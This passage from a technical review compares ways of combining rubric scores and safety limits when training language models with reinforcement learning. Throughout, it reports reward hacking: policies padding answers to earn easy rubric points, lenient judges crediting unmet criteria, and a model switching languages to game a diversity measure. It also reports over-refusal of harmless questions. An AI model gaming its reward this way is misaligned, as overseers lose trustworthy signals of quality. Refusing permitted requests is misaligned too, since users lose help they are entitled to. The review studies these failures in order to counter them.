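The strict all-or-nothing rule may not explain the better results. A version with partial credit for each group did about as well, at 36.3 on appropriateness and 35.1 on coverage. Putting every criterion into one group gave 36.9 on appropriateness but only 33.5 on coverage. In that version, about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers got identical rewards, so GRPO had no reward differences to learn from in those sets. None of the successful versions gives separate points for each small criterion.

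ProRubric also leaves much of the problem in place. Its appropriateness score of 36.8 is far below the untrained model's 54.1. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell to 50.3 after 50 training steps and 35.3 after 300, compared with 35.9 and 23.8 under the sum. One reason is that ProRubric still adds the groups' points together, so an answer to the accident question that fails the emergency group can earn 174 of 233 points, or 75%.

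Combining ProRubric with the mild drift penalty worked better than either alone. The model scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, keeping about half of its coverage gain and losing only 6.1 points of appropriateness.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced all these scores. On a separate set of physician labels, its agreement with individual physicians was 0.62, close to the 0.65 among the physicians themselves, but on complex responses its agreement was 0.45 and theirs was 0.57. It also wrote ProRubric's group descriptions, though appropriateness changed by less than two points when another model wrote them. When GPT-5.6-luna did the scoring, ProRubric also scored higher than the sum, 20.3 to 14.4. But the version that grouped the original criteria without rewriting them scored 22.4, so the rewriting may not help.

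The effect of the weighted sum varied by field. On a general test of appropriateness, scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. This may be partly because merely naming an item earned much less in writing than in medicine. But adding unrequested material earned points in all four fields, and the study doesn't explain the improvement in writing.

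Collecting many small points is the right behaviour when a user wants a complete list. On ResearchQA, a set of questions that call for a survey of research, the 4B model scored 62.9 with the sum and 61.1 with ProRubric. ProRubric's answers tended to summarize the main methods and leave out less common ones.

### One score for the whole list

The simplest alternative to the sum was to have the judge read the full rubric and give the answer one score from 1 to 10. This did about as well as ProRubric. With the 8B model, it gave slightly higher appropriateness, 47.6 compared with 45.8. An overall judgment, which collapses the criteria earliest, did slightly better here than keeping them separate and adding them up.

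Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already compared whole-list scoring with fixed weighted sums in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Whole-list scoring gave their best results overall. They found that fixed weighted sums are easier to interpret but can be brittle, and they left the choice to practitioners.

A judge still seems to need the list of criteria, but it can give an overall score without adding up a separate score for each one. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' comparisons on HealthBench, a model trained on overall scores from a judge that saw a rubric reached 35.9%, compared with 23.9% when the judge had no rubric. The best method in the *CriterAlign* experiments similarly did without a sum, passing separate verdicts to a final judge.

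A whole-list score also hides how the judge weighed the criteria, and a general impression can influence it more easily. In science, where the criteria often require a specific derivation, whole-list scoring raised appropriateness by at most 3.2 points over the sum, while ProRubric raised it by 7.5.

The combining rule matters less when no model is being trained on the scores. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts the same and compared several ways of weighting and grouping them to evaluate answers. None gave a consistent improvement, and the design of the criteria mattered more. This is compatible with the medical results because a policy in training adapts to the scoring rule, while existing answers stay the same.

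### Missing criteria and lenient judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) had earlier reported a similar reversal but explained it differently. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics, then asked three leading language models to compare its answers with the original model's. In medicine, these judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

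On seven-point scales, the trained model's completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics left out. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or padded.

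Their evidence is correlational and comes from one training run per setting. They also used a weighted sum throughout, so their experiments can't separate the effect of missing criteria from the effect of adding scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides better evidence that the combining rule matters, because it keeps the criteria the same and changes how they combine.

But the same study also provides evidence for Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. The researchers added to every rubric a heavily weighted criterion that the answer address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Under the weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping the original criteria did. It also raised appropriateness to 43.1 with ProRubric and to 44.1 with whole-list scoring. Missing criteria and the weighted sum therefore both seem to contribute to the problem.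 The test somewhat favors the added criterion, because it closely resembles the physician criteria used in the evaluation.

The judge can be a third cause. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the answer's true quality plus bias and random error, and points out that training can raise the bias instead of the quality. Mahmoud and colleagues found that when GPT-4o-mini, a lenient judge, provided the rewards for the medical model, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, and overall quality fell less than half as much.

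The evidence against this explanation in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is weaker than it first appears, because the researchers tried other judges only for evaluation. The same small model always supplied the training rewards, and a stricter judge might have prevented some of the damage under the weighted sum.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) focuses on criteria that depend on one another. For example, an answer shouldn't get credit for explaining a diagnosis if the diagnosis is wrong. A weighted sum doesn't account for such dependencies, so the paper replaces it with a graph that records them.

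### Rubric Dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep the weighted sum but randomly remove about 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step. They score all the sampled answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. This is meant to keep a policy from relying on one trick, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to seem well organized, because the criterion that rewards it is often missing.

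Qwen3 models were trained on rewards from GPT-4o-mini, and their answers were regularly checked by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8B medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

The table gives the 8B models' scores from the stronger judge.

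| Field | Training | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | Full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the best score but slowed the decline that followed. In science, the score had still fallen 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Removing similarly worded criteria as a group improved the later scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the fields and model sizes. Giving more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differed worked less well than the ordinary sum. Almost all of these results come from single runs.

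A developer could also stop training near the peak, if it can afford regular checks with a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal. They let the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is hidden. In each of their main runs, this gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' score. But those judges also scored answers using the rubric, so the signal could miss damage that the rubric doesn't cover.

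Dropout does not remove the incentive to compensate. If f is the share of criteria dropped, Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

average advantage = (1 − f) × advantage with the full rubric

variance of the advantage = f × (1 − f) × sum of (weight × lead on each criterion)²

An answer's lead on a criterion is how far it scores above the group's average. Suppose half the criteria are dropped at random. An answer that leads by 10 weighted points on one criterion then has an average total lead of 5, with a standard deviation of 5. An answer that leads by one weighted point on each of ten criteria has the same average total lead, but a standard deviation of only 1.6.

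So ten points from easy criteria still offset failure on an essential criterion worth ten, and the signal from the essential criterion becomes noisier. Dropping criteria may discourage a policy from exploiting a single flawed one, but it could also make it harder for the policy to learn that one criterion matters more than the rest. Yang and colleagues suggest never dropping certain criteria, though they haven't tested this.

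## Limits, gates and products in place of a weighted sum

A developer can replace the weighted sum with a rule that directly limits how much a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. The table compares several such rules with the sum, using the earlier answers A (4 for correctness, 1 for clarity) and B (2 for each).

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 4 | A |
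| Lowest score | 1 | 2 | B |
| Product | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Sum, but zero if clarity is below 2 | 0 | 4 | B |
| Strict priority to correctness | 4, then 1 | 2, then 2 | A |

The product allows compensation, but the lower a score falls, the more the other score must rise to offset each further point lost. Raising A's clarity from 1 to 2 would add 4 to its product, while lowering its correctness from 4 to 3 would subtract only 1. A gate, as in the fourth row, blocks compensation below a threshold and uses the ordinary sum above it.

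A constraint can also apply to a policy's average score instead of to each answer. Suppose a developer wants the highest average correctness, with an average clarity of at least 1.5. A policy that gives A and B equally often meets this limit exactly, and its average correctness is 3.

### Separate labels and a limit in Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) took limits of this kind from an existing branch of reinforcement learning and applied them to training language models. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe, meaning it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, or unsafe. They then ranked answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so they didn't have to decide which mattered more. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed reply ranks higher than a refusal for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness.

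A reward model learns to predict helpfulness from these labels, and a cost model learns to predict harm. Unsafe answers should get a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. The cost model needs the safe and unsafe labels because comparisons determine only the differences between scores, and a limit also requires a meaningful zero.

Dai and colleagues wanted the highest average reward with no answer costing more than zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible answer, so they limited the average cost instead. Training then maximizes:

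combined reward = reward − λ × cost

Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training adjusts to enforce the limit. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while the average is below it.

In the example with A and B, the multiplier λ becomes the weight on clarity. A's combined reward is 4 + λ and B's is 2 + 2λ. If λ is below 2, training favours A, average clarity falls below 1.5, and λ rises. If λ is above 2, training favours B and λ falls. The multiplier therefore moves toward 2, where A and B have the same combined reward.

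Separate questions made the crowdworkers more consistent. They agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. If chance agreement was 50%, as in a forced choice between two answers, these figures correspond to kappas of 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23. In the researchers' own quality checks, the approval rate for annotations was at least 90% with separate questions and below 80% with the single question. Crowdworkers still found it hard to judge helpfulness and harmlessness independently, so the researchers wrote two guides to explain the separation.

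Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the answers from the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of training. The researchers also added new attack prompts between rounds, so the drop can't all be attributed to the limit. When they instead trained a model on the overall preferences, using answers from the first round, it became more helpful but improved much less on harmlessness.

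They also compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one criterion at the other's expense. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but GPT-4 still rated the resulting answers below Safe RLHF's.

### Whether a limit avoids the collapse

Safe RLHF still uses a weighted sum at every training step. Helpfulness has a weight of 1 / (1 + λ) and harmlessness λ / (1 + λ), so harmlessness has three quarters of the total weight when λ is 3. A very helpful answer can still earn a higher combined reward than a safer one. But people set a limit on harm instead of choosing the weights themselves, and training finds the weights.

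In theory, a fixed weight could do nearly as well, since weighted sums can reach the whole Pareto front if training is perfect and policies can be random. The advantage over the seven fixed weights must therefore come from gaps between the weights tested or from changing the weight during training. Repeating the training with λ fixed at its final value would help separate these explanations.

Developers rarely know the right weight in advance, and it changes as the model does. By the third round, the model was already fairly safe, and training mostly maintained that level while improving helpfulness. A large fixed weight on safety would have kept rewarding safer answers. The limit has no natural unit, so an average cost of zero doesn't correspond to any particular rate of harmful answers. Dai and colleagues add an adjustable offset to control that rate.

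### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

A limit on the average cost also allows a new kind of compensation, in which safe answers offset dangerous ones instead of one criterion offsetting another. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". A policy can meet the limit by making its safe answers even more cautious while leaving the dangerous ones unchanged.

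They demonstrated the problem on a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the average limit didn't make the model safer, because the model already met the limit.

Their remedy is to replace each negative cost with zero before averaging:

counted cost = max(cost, 0)

The example now averages 0.5 and fails. The average can reach zero only if no answer is unsafe. Safe answers are trained for helpfulness alone, while unsafe ones also incur a penalty. The weight of that penalty grows with each violation, up to a cap.

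For this weight, Peng and colleagues use a penalty that never falls instead of an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. They do so because the standard proof that a multiplier finds the best policy assumes that some policy can meet the limit with room to spare, and no policy can when the lowest possible cost is zero.

The table shows the share of safe answers according to the cost model and GPT-4, along with the change in average helpfulness according to the reward model.

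| Training | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
| Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| Peng and colleagues | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | 41.59% | 21.98% | – |
| Safe RLHF | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| Peng and colleagues | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

Counting only violations made both models' answers safer without making them less helpful. But the cost model also supplied the training signal, so its figures may be too favourable. GPT-4, which judged mostly different prompts, still rated more than a quarter of the answers unsafe, so penalizing every violation falls well short of preventing them all.

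A developer could instead limit the share of unsafe answers by giving each unsafe answer a penalty of 1 and each safe answer a penalty of 0. Extra caution in a safe answer would no longer earn credit, but a mildly unsafe answer would count as much as a catastrophic one.

### Confidence bounds and fixed penalties

A policy can also pass an average limit by luck, because developers can test only a sample of its answers. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this in two steps. They train under a stricter limit, which adds a margin to the average cost based on how much costs vary. Then they test the finished model on prompts kept out of training and calculate an upper bound:

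upper bound = average cost + t × standard deviation / √(number of answers)

The number t depends on the desired confidence. If the bound exceeds the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found", and people decide what to do, such as going back to the original model. At 90% confidence, the chance that the procedure releases a model that breaks the limit should be at most 10%.

In the example with 99 safe answers and one very costly answer, the standard deviation is 5.1 and t is 1.29. The upper bound is 0.17, so the model fails. If 10,000 answers had costs in the same proportions, the average would be more certain and the bound would fall to −0.42. The model would then pass, even though dangerous answers would be just as common.

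Chittepu and colleagues' version of Llama3.2-3B beat Safe RLHF in GPT-4's comparisons on 100 prompts, by 55% to 30% on helpfulness and 46% to 29% on harmlessness, with the rest ties. They also trained models under five limits, from 0 down to −12. Their method met all five and Safe RLHF failed to meet the two strictest, but they ran each case only once. In a separate test of the guarantee, a smaller model met the limit in all 30 trials. That is consistent with a failure rate of at most 10%, but 30 trials are too few to show that the rate is much lower. Every model passed the safety test, so the trials don't show how reliably the test rejects an unsafe model.

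The guarantee assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in testing, which attackers won't do. It also covers only the cost model's scores. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons without the safe and unsafe labels, so a cost of zero need not match the boundary between safe and unsafe answers.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, simplify the training by fixing the penalty in advance:

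objective = average reward − λ × max(average cost − limit, 0)

The penalty disappears once the average meets the limit. They object that Safe RLHF's changing multiplier guarantees compliance only on average over training, although developers release a single final model. If λ is instead fixed and large enough, the best policy can exceed the limit only slightly. For example, if rewards range from 0 to 10, setting λ to 100 keeps the excess to at most 0.1. In practice, they choose a moderate λ by experiment rather than calculating the value the theorem requires.

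Human judges compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They preferred it by 677 to 455 for harmlessness and by 602 to 503 for helpfulness. But Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Their limit still applies to the average, so the example with one answer that has a very high cost score would pass. They chose to limit the average because they expect a limit on every possible answer to make training brittle.

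### Gates on essential criteria

A gate controls each answer's reward directly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use gates to train a model that answers questions about images. Their rubrics divide criteria into essential ones, such as naming the right object, and additional ones, such as describing a useful detail. Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 1, and the reward is:

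reward = content gate × format gate × (w₁ × score₁ + … + wₖ × scoreₖ)

The content gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. The format gate is 0 if the answer gets stuck repeating itself or mixes languages.

Suppose one essential criterion has a weight of 3 and two additional criteria have weights of 2 and 1. Under a plain sum, an answer that meets only the essential criterion scores 3, and so does an answer that meets only the two additional criteria. With the gate, the second answer scores 0 because it fails the essential criterion. The gate is stricter than grouping clinical criteria, where an answer that fails the emergency group can still earn points from other groups.

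Across 15 tests, the model averaged 73.5 before training. Rewarding only the final answer raised this to between 76.4 and 77.4 on three sets of training data, while the gated rubrics raised it to between 77.7 and 78.2. The published ablations test changes to the judge and don't isolate the gate, so the gate's share of this gain is unknown. On responses that discussed a problem without giving a final answer, the judge gave undeserved credit 11.5% of the time. This rose to 15.1% without a program to check the extracted answers, and to 15.7% when the judge could see the correct answers and the image.

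Gates also make judging errors more serious, because wrongly failing one essential criterion removes an answer's entire reward, while in a sum it removes only that criterion's points. Yu and colleagues' judge scored 95.0% of individual criteria correctly, but with about three criteria per answer, it got every criterion right for only 87.3% of answers. If a judge wrongly fails a met criterion 5% of the time and its errors are independent, an answer that meets all its essential criteria loses its reward 14% of the time when there are three criteria and 40% of the time when there are ten.

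Yu and colleagues also rescale the scores within each group of sampled answers to run from 0 to 1 before applying the gate, so an answer can fail even if its raw score is above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, raw scores of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.9 become 0, 0.33 and 1, and the answer that scored 0.6 fails.

Gates can also leave training without a signal. If only 5% of a model's answers pass and GRPO samples eight per prompt, 66% of groups will have no passing answer. All eight answers in those groups get a reward of zero, so the policy learns nothing from them. A weighted sum would still give them different scores, though it might reward the wrong things.

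### Strict priority as a training rule

Giving safety strict priority rarely works with a cost model, because helpfulness would count only when two answers had the same cost, and that almost never happens. An answer with a cost of −3.21 would beat a much more helpful one with a cost of −3.20. A developer can avoid this by treating all answers below some cost as equally safe, which in effect turns strict priority into a gate.

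Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, tested such a rule on a model that practises caring for a simulated dementia patient. A separate judge checks each dialogue for serious violations, such as coercing a patient who is becoming more upset. Training then uses:

- the normal advantage if the dialogue has no violation
- a fixed advantage of −λ if it has one

The penalty applies after the dialogues have been compared, so training still discourages violations when every dialogue in the group contains one. A gate that sets rewards to zero would give no signal in that case. The normal advantage combines five ranked scores, each between −1 and 1, so λ must exceed 5 to put every unsafe dialogue below every safe one.

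Adding only this veto to GDPO cut violations from 7.6% to 2.8% of dialogues but lowered the quality of care from 0.74 to 0.72. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to more conservative behaviour. With their other changes, which included feedback after each turn, the veto cut violations from 6.8% to 2.1% while average quality stayed at 0.82. A veto therefore does not have to make the model less useful if other rewards teach it what to do instead.

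As the continuity axiom implies, a policy trained with a finite penalty like this one can still risk rare violations if the behaviour that risks them earns enough reward elsewhere.

### Multiplying quality by diversity

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, use a product to keep a model from giving everyone the same answer. Their method, DARLING, samples several answers to a prompt and uses a classifier to find those that mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning:

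reward = quality × diversity

Suppose two of four jokes use the same pun and the other two are unlike any others. The repeated jokes have a diversity of 2/3 and the original ones have a diversity of 1. If the reward is quality multiplied by diversity, a repeated joke with a quality of 0.9 gets 0.6, less than the 0.7 for an original joke with a quality of 0.7. An answer with a quality of zero gets no reward, whereas a sum would still reward its originality.

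The researchers compared multiplying quality and diversity with adding them, using Llama-3.1-8B. Before adding the two, they put them on a common scale. The last row shows the number of distinct answers on a novelty test, and the other rows show win rates.

| Test | Quality only | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 48.74% | 53.17% | 55.15% |
| Creative writing | 61.1% | 69.2% | 68.8% |
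| Hard prompts | 33.9% | 32.7% | 31.1% |
| Distinct answers | 2.08 | 5.23 | 5.49 |

Multiplying quality by diversity scored about 2 points higher than a weighted sum on general instructions, and the differences on creative writing and hard prompts were within the margin of error. Li and colleagues prefer the product mainly because it needs no weights. Rewarding diversity mattered more than how they combined it with quality. The benefit of rewarding diversity is also smaller than it appears in the table, because DARLING also doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation. Removing that division alone raised the quality-only model from 48.74% to 52.57% on general instructions.

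In mathematics, quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so multiplying quality by diversity works as a gate that rewards diversity only when the answer is correct. DARLING raised average accuracy over GRPO by 3.51 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.90 points for a 14-billion-parameter one.

But when the researchers measured diversity by counting unusual four-word sequences instead, the smaller model's accuracy fell slightly below GRPO's, from 23.40% to 22.49%. The model had learned to switch languages or add remarks about how hard the problem was. A product can withhold reward from wrong answers, but it can't stop a policy from exploiting a poor diversity measure in correct ones. When a quality score is negative, multiplying it by diversity also punishes an original answer more than a copy.

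### Misjudged and conflicting limits

A limit can make a model refuse harmless requests if the cost model scores dangerous words as dangerous advice. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model gave an unsafe score to the reply "No—social engineering is dangerous and unethical; do not attempt it." Of 1,000 answers from their own model, it rejected at least 625 that human experts considered safe. To lower its measured cost, a policy would have to avoid such words, even in warnings.

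Pandit and colleagues blame this partly on training with comparisons. Six answers to one prompt give 15 comparisons but only six safety labels, so the comparisons can push the less safe of two harmless answers above the limit of zero. Dai and colleagues had reported that their cost models classified 85% to 96% of answers correctly on their own test data. The gap suggests that a limit that works on familiar prompts can be badly misplaced on others, though Pandit and colleagues chose the new prompts and were promoting a rival cost model.

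Limits also give no guidance when they conflict. Suppose a developer requires scores of at least 3 for correctness and 2 for clarity. Answer A fails on clarity and answer B fails on correctness, so a gate gives both a reward of zero. If the model never produces an answer that meets both requirements, GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

Average limits can conflict in the same way. If average correctness must be at least 3 and average clarity at least 1.8, the first limit requires at least half the answers to be A, while the second allows at most a fifth. With Lagrange multipliers, both weights keep rising, and their balance depends partly on how fast each one adjusts. With fixed penalties, the policy meets the correctness limit and breaks the clarity limit unless the penalty on clarity is more than twice the penalty on correctness. The developer then has to decide how much correctness a gain in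 clarity is worth, as with a weighted sum.

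## Keeping the criteria adjustable after training

A developer who can't decide how much correctness to give up for clarity can leave the decision to the user or the operator (the company that runs the system). Several designs allow the weights on these criteria to be changed without retraining the model.

| Design | What the developer stores | What happens when the weights change |
|---|---|---|
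| Settings in the prompt | One model | The prompt changes |
| Averaged models | One model per criterion | Someone recomputes the parameters |
| Preference vectors | A base model and one vector per criterion | Someone recomputes the parameters |
| Separate output heads | A shared network and one output layer per criterion | Each next word gets different probabilities |
| Mixed policies | A shared network and one learned prefix per policy | Each next word gets different probabilities |
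| Reward–cost balance | An unchanged model, a reward model and a cost model | The system picks a different answer from the same candidates |

### Settings in the prompt

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, objected that RLHF gives a model implicit values that users can't control. Their method uses imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Developers train one model on human ratings to predict an answer's scores on several qualities, then use it to label a large collection of existing answers. A language model then learns to reproduce each answer from its prompt and scores. After training, users can request particular scores, such as 4 for correctness and 1 for verbosity.

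This training doesn't require ranking a long, correct answer against a short, careless one, because each is a good example of its own profile. Users indicate which profile they prefer in their request.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 70B using the HelpSteer ratings. Turning up verbosity lengthened the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters, while turning up complexity raised the reading level only from 8.5 to 9.1 US school grades. They measured only the quality that each setting controls, so the test doesn't show whether the longer answers were also less correct. For their main comparison, they set all five HelpSteer criteria, including verbosity, to 4. Anyone who leaves the settings at these defaults is also accepting a choice of priorities.

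When no answer can match a requested profile, the profile is less informative than a set of weights because it doesn't show which quality to give up. For example, a user might ask for an answer that is both complete and one sentence long when no such answer exists. Wang and colleagues later noted that SteerLM doesn't explicitly make answers match the requested scores. Their revised version samples several answers to each request and trains the model toward those whose predicted scores fit the requested ones. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own variant of SteerLM drifted very far from the starting model. Lists of requested scores remain a standard point of comparison, for example in *Steerable by Design* (2026).

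Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, put weights in the prompt instead of scores. For each training prompt, their method draws random weights, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and adds them to the front. The model generates two answers, a separate reward model for each criterion scores both, and DPO treats the answer with the higher weighted sum of scores as preferred. Because the weights vary, the model learns how its answers should depend on them.

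The experiments covered 11 weight settings on two small versions of Google's PaLM 2. The criteria were helpfulness and harmlessness in one task and two measures of summary quality in another. The model offered better trade-offs than a reinforcement learning version of the same idea and a method based on requesting scores.

The results depended on how Gupta and colleagues drew the weights. In the first task, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. In the summary task, drawing mostly balanced weights produced a model that behaved much the same at every setting. They acknowledge that weights in a prompt can guide the outcome but can't guarantee it.

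### Averaging and adding parameters

*Rewarded soups* (2023) proposes training a separate copy of the model for each criterion and averaging the copies' parameters afterwards:

new parameters = w₁ × parameters of model 1 + … + wₖ × parameters of model k

The averaged model isn't trained directly, and averaging doesn't guarantee that it will behave like a compromise. Averaging tends to work when the copies start from the same model and stay close to it. Gupta and colleagues averaged specialists trained with online DPO. Each specialist scored highest on its own criterion but poorly on the other, so the mixtures offered worse trade-offs than the model that reads weights from the prompt.

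Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, add differences between models instead. For each criterion, they train one model on people's preferences and another on the same preferences with the labels swapped, so that it learns to be unhelpful, for example. Subtraction gives a preference vector:

helpfulness vector = parameters of helpful model − parameters of unhelpful model

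new parameters = base parameters + a × helpfulness vector + b × harmlessness vector

The coefficients a and b don't have to add up to one, and a negative coefficient reverses the effect. Changing them takes seconds. The table compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o scored them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and both coefficients were 1.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless questions refused | Training time |
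|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged models | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% | 31 hours |
| Safe RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% | 19 hours |
| One DPO model, safety ranked first | 5.60 | 6.53 | 6.7% | 1 hour |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% | 4 hours |

Preference vectors gave the most helpful model here, but the two slower methods gave more harmless ones. The vectors' low refusal rate seems to come from the training algorithm, since they were built with DPO, while the averaged models and Safe RLHF used PPO. When Liang and colleagues built the vectors with PPO, refusals rose to 69.8%.

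They varied both coefficients from −1 to 1 and found that helpfulness and harmlessness changed smoothly, with little conflict between the two. On Llama-3.2-3B, they also tested vectors for emotionally supportive counselling and for honesty about the limits of the model's knowledge, and adding these had clearer side effects. A separate preference model scored each criterion, so the columns aren't on the same scale.

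| Vectors added | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Counselling | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| Same, plus counselling | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| Same, plus honesty instead | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

The counselling vector greatly improved counselling but lowered the scores on the other three criteria, and honesty fell below the base model's score. Storing the criteria separately therefore doesn't make them independent, because all the vectors change the same parameters.

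### Combining predictions word by word

Other designs combine the criteria each time the model picks a token (a word or part of a word). Before each pick, the model's final layer, called the output head, gives every possible next token a number called a logit. The model then converts the logits into probabilities.

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, give one shared network a separate output head for each criterion. Their method, MAH-DPO, trains each head on preference pairs for its own criterion. When the model writes an answer, it combines the heads:

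combined logit = w₁ × logit from head 1 + … + wₖ × logit from head k

For example, suppose the next word must be "probably" or "certainly". One head gives them logits of 2 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. With equal weights, the model picks "probably" 62% of the time. This rises to 80% if the first head's weight is 0.8 and falls to 40% if that weight is 0.2.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems. A language model judged how engaging the explanations were.

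| Model | Accuracy | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.711 | 0.501 |
| One DPO model trained on all the preferences | 0.725 | 0.716 |
| Averaged DPO models | 0.726 | 0.735 |
| Accuracy head only | 0.735 | 0.867 |
| Engagement head only | 0.727 | 0.884 |
| Both heads equally | 0.725 | 0.873 |

Moving all the weight from the accuracy head to the engagement head lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points and raised engagement by 1.7, so reweighting had little effect on either criterion. Most of the gain over ordinary DPO was present at every weighting, probably because the shared network trains on an equally weighted sum of both heads' losses. Much of the collapse therefore happens during training, before anyone adjusts the weights.

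Shen and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data where preferences for helpfulness and honesty disagreed. Training one DPO model on all the pairs lowered helpfulness from 0.580 to 0.340 and honesty from 0.304 to 0.073. An equal mix of heads reached 0.612 and 0.353. MODPO, which fixes the weights during training, did almost as well, at 0.613 and 0.339. The losses therefore came from pooling contradictory labels as if they measured the same thing, and fixed weights were enough to avoid most of them.

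Another method gave stronger control but had larger side effects. Shen and colleagues had another model score several candidates for each step of an answer and keep the best one, instead of changing the heads. In mathematics, choosing candidates for accuracy raised accuracy from 0.685 to 0.799 but lowered engagement from 0.513 to 0.455. In programming tutorials, it raised accuracy from 0.640 to 0.713 and lowered engagement from 0.338 to 0.266.

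### Mixing policies instead of rewards

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, train a policy for each criterion. Their method, PRISM, uses one shared network with a short learned prefix for each policy, which steers the network much as a prompt would. An extra policy learns to produce answers that fail on at least one criterion, and PRISM subtracts its logits:

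combined logit = α₁ × logit from policy 1 + … + αₖ × logit from policy k − γ × logit from failure policy

The α weights add up to 1 + γ.

Despite the paper's title, this is close to a weighted sum of rewards. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy for a single reward R gives each answer a probability proportional to:

original probability × e^(η × R)

Here η controls how far the policy may move. Adding weighted logits amounts to raising each policy's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplying them. Without the failure policy, the result is proportional to:

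original probability × e^(η × (α₁ × R₁ + … + αₖ × Rₖ))

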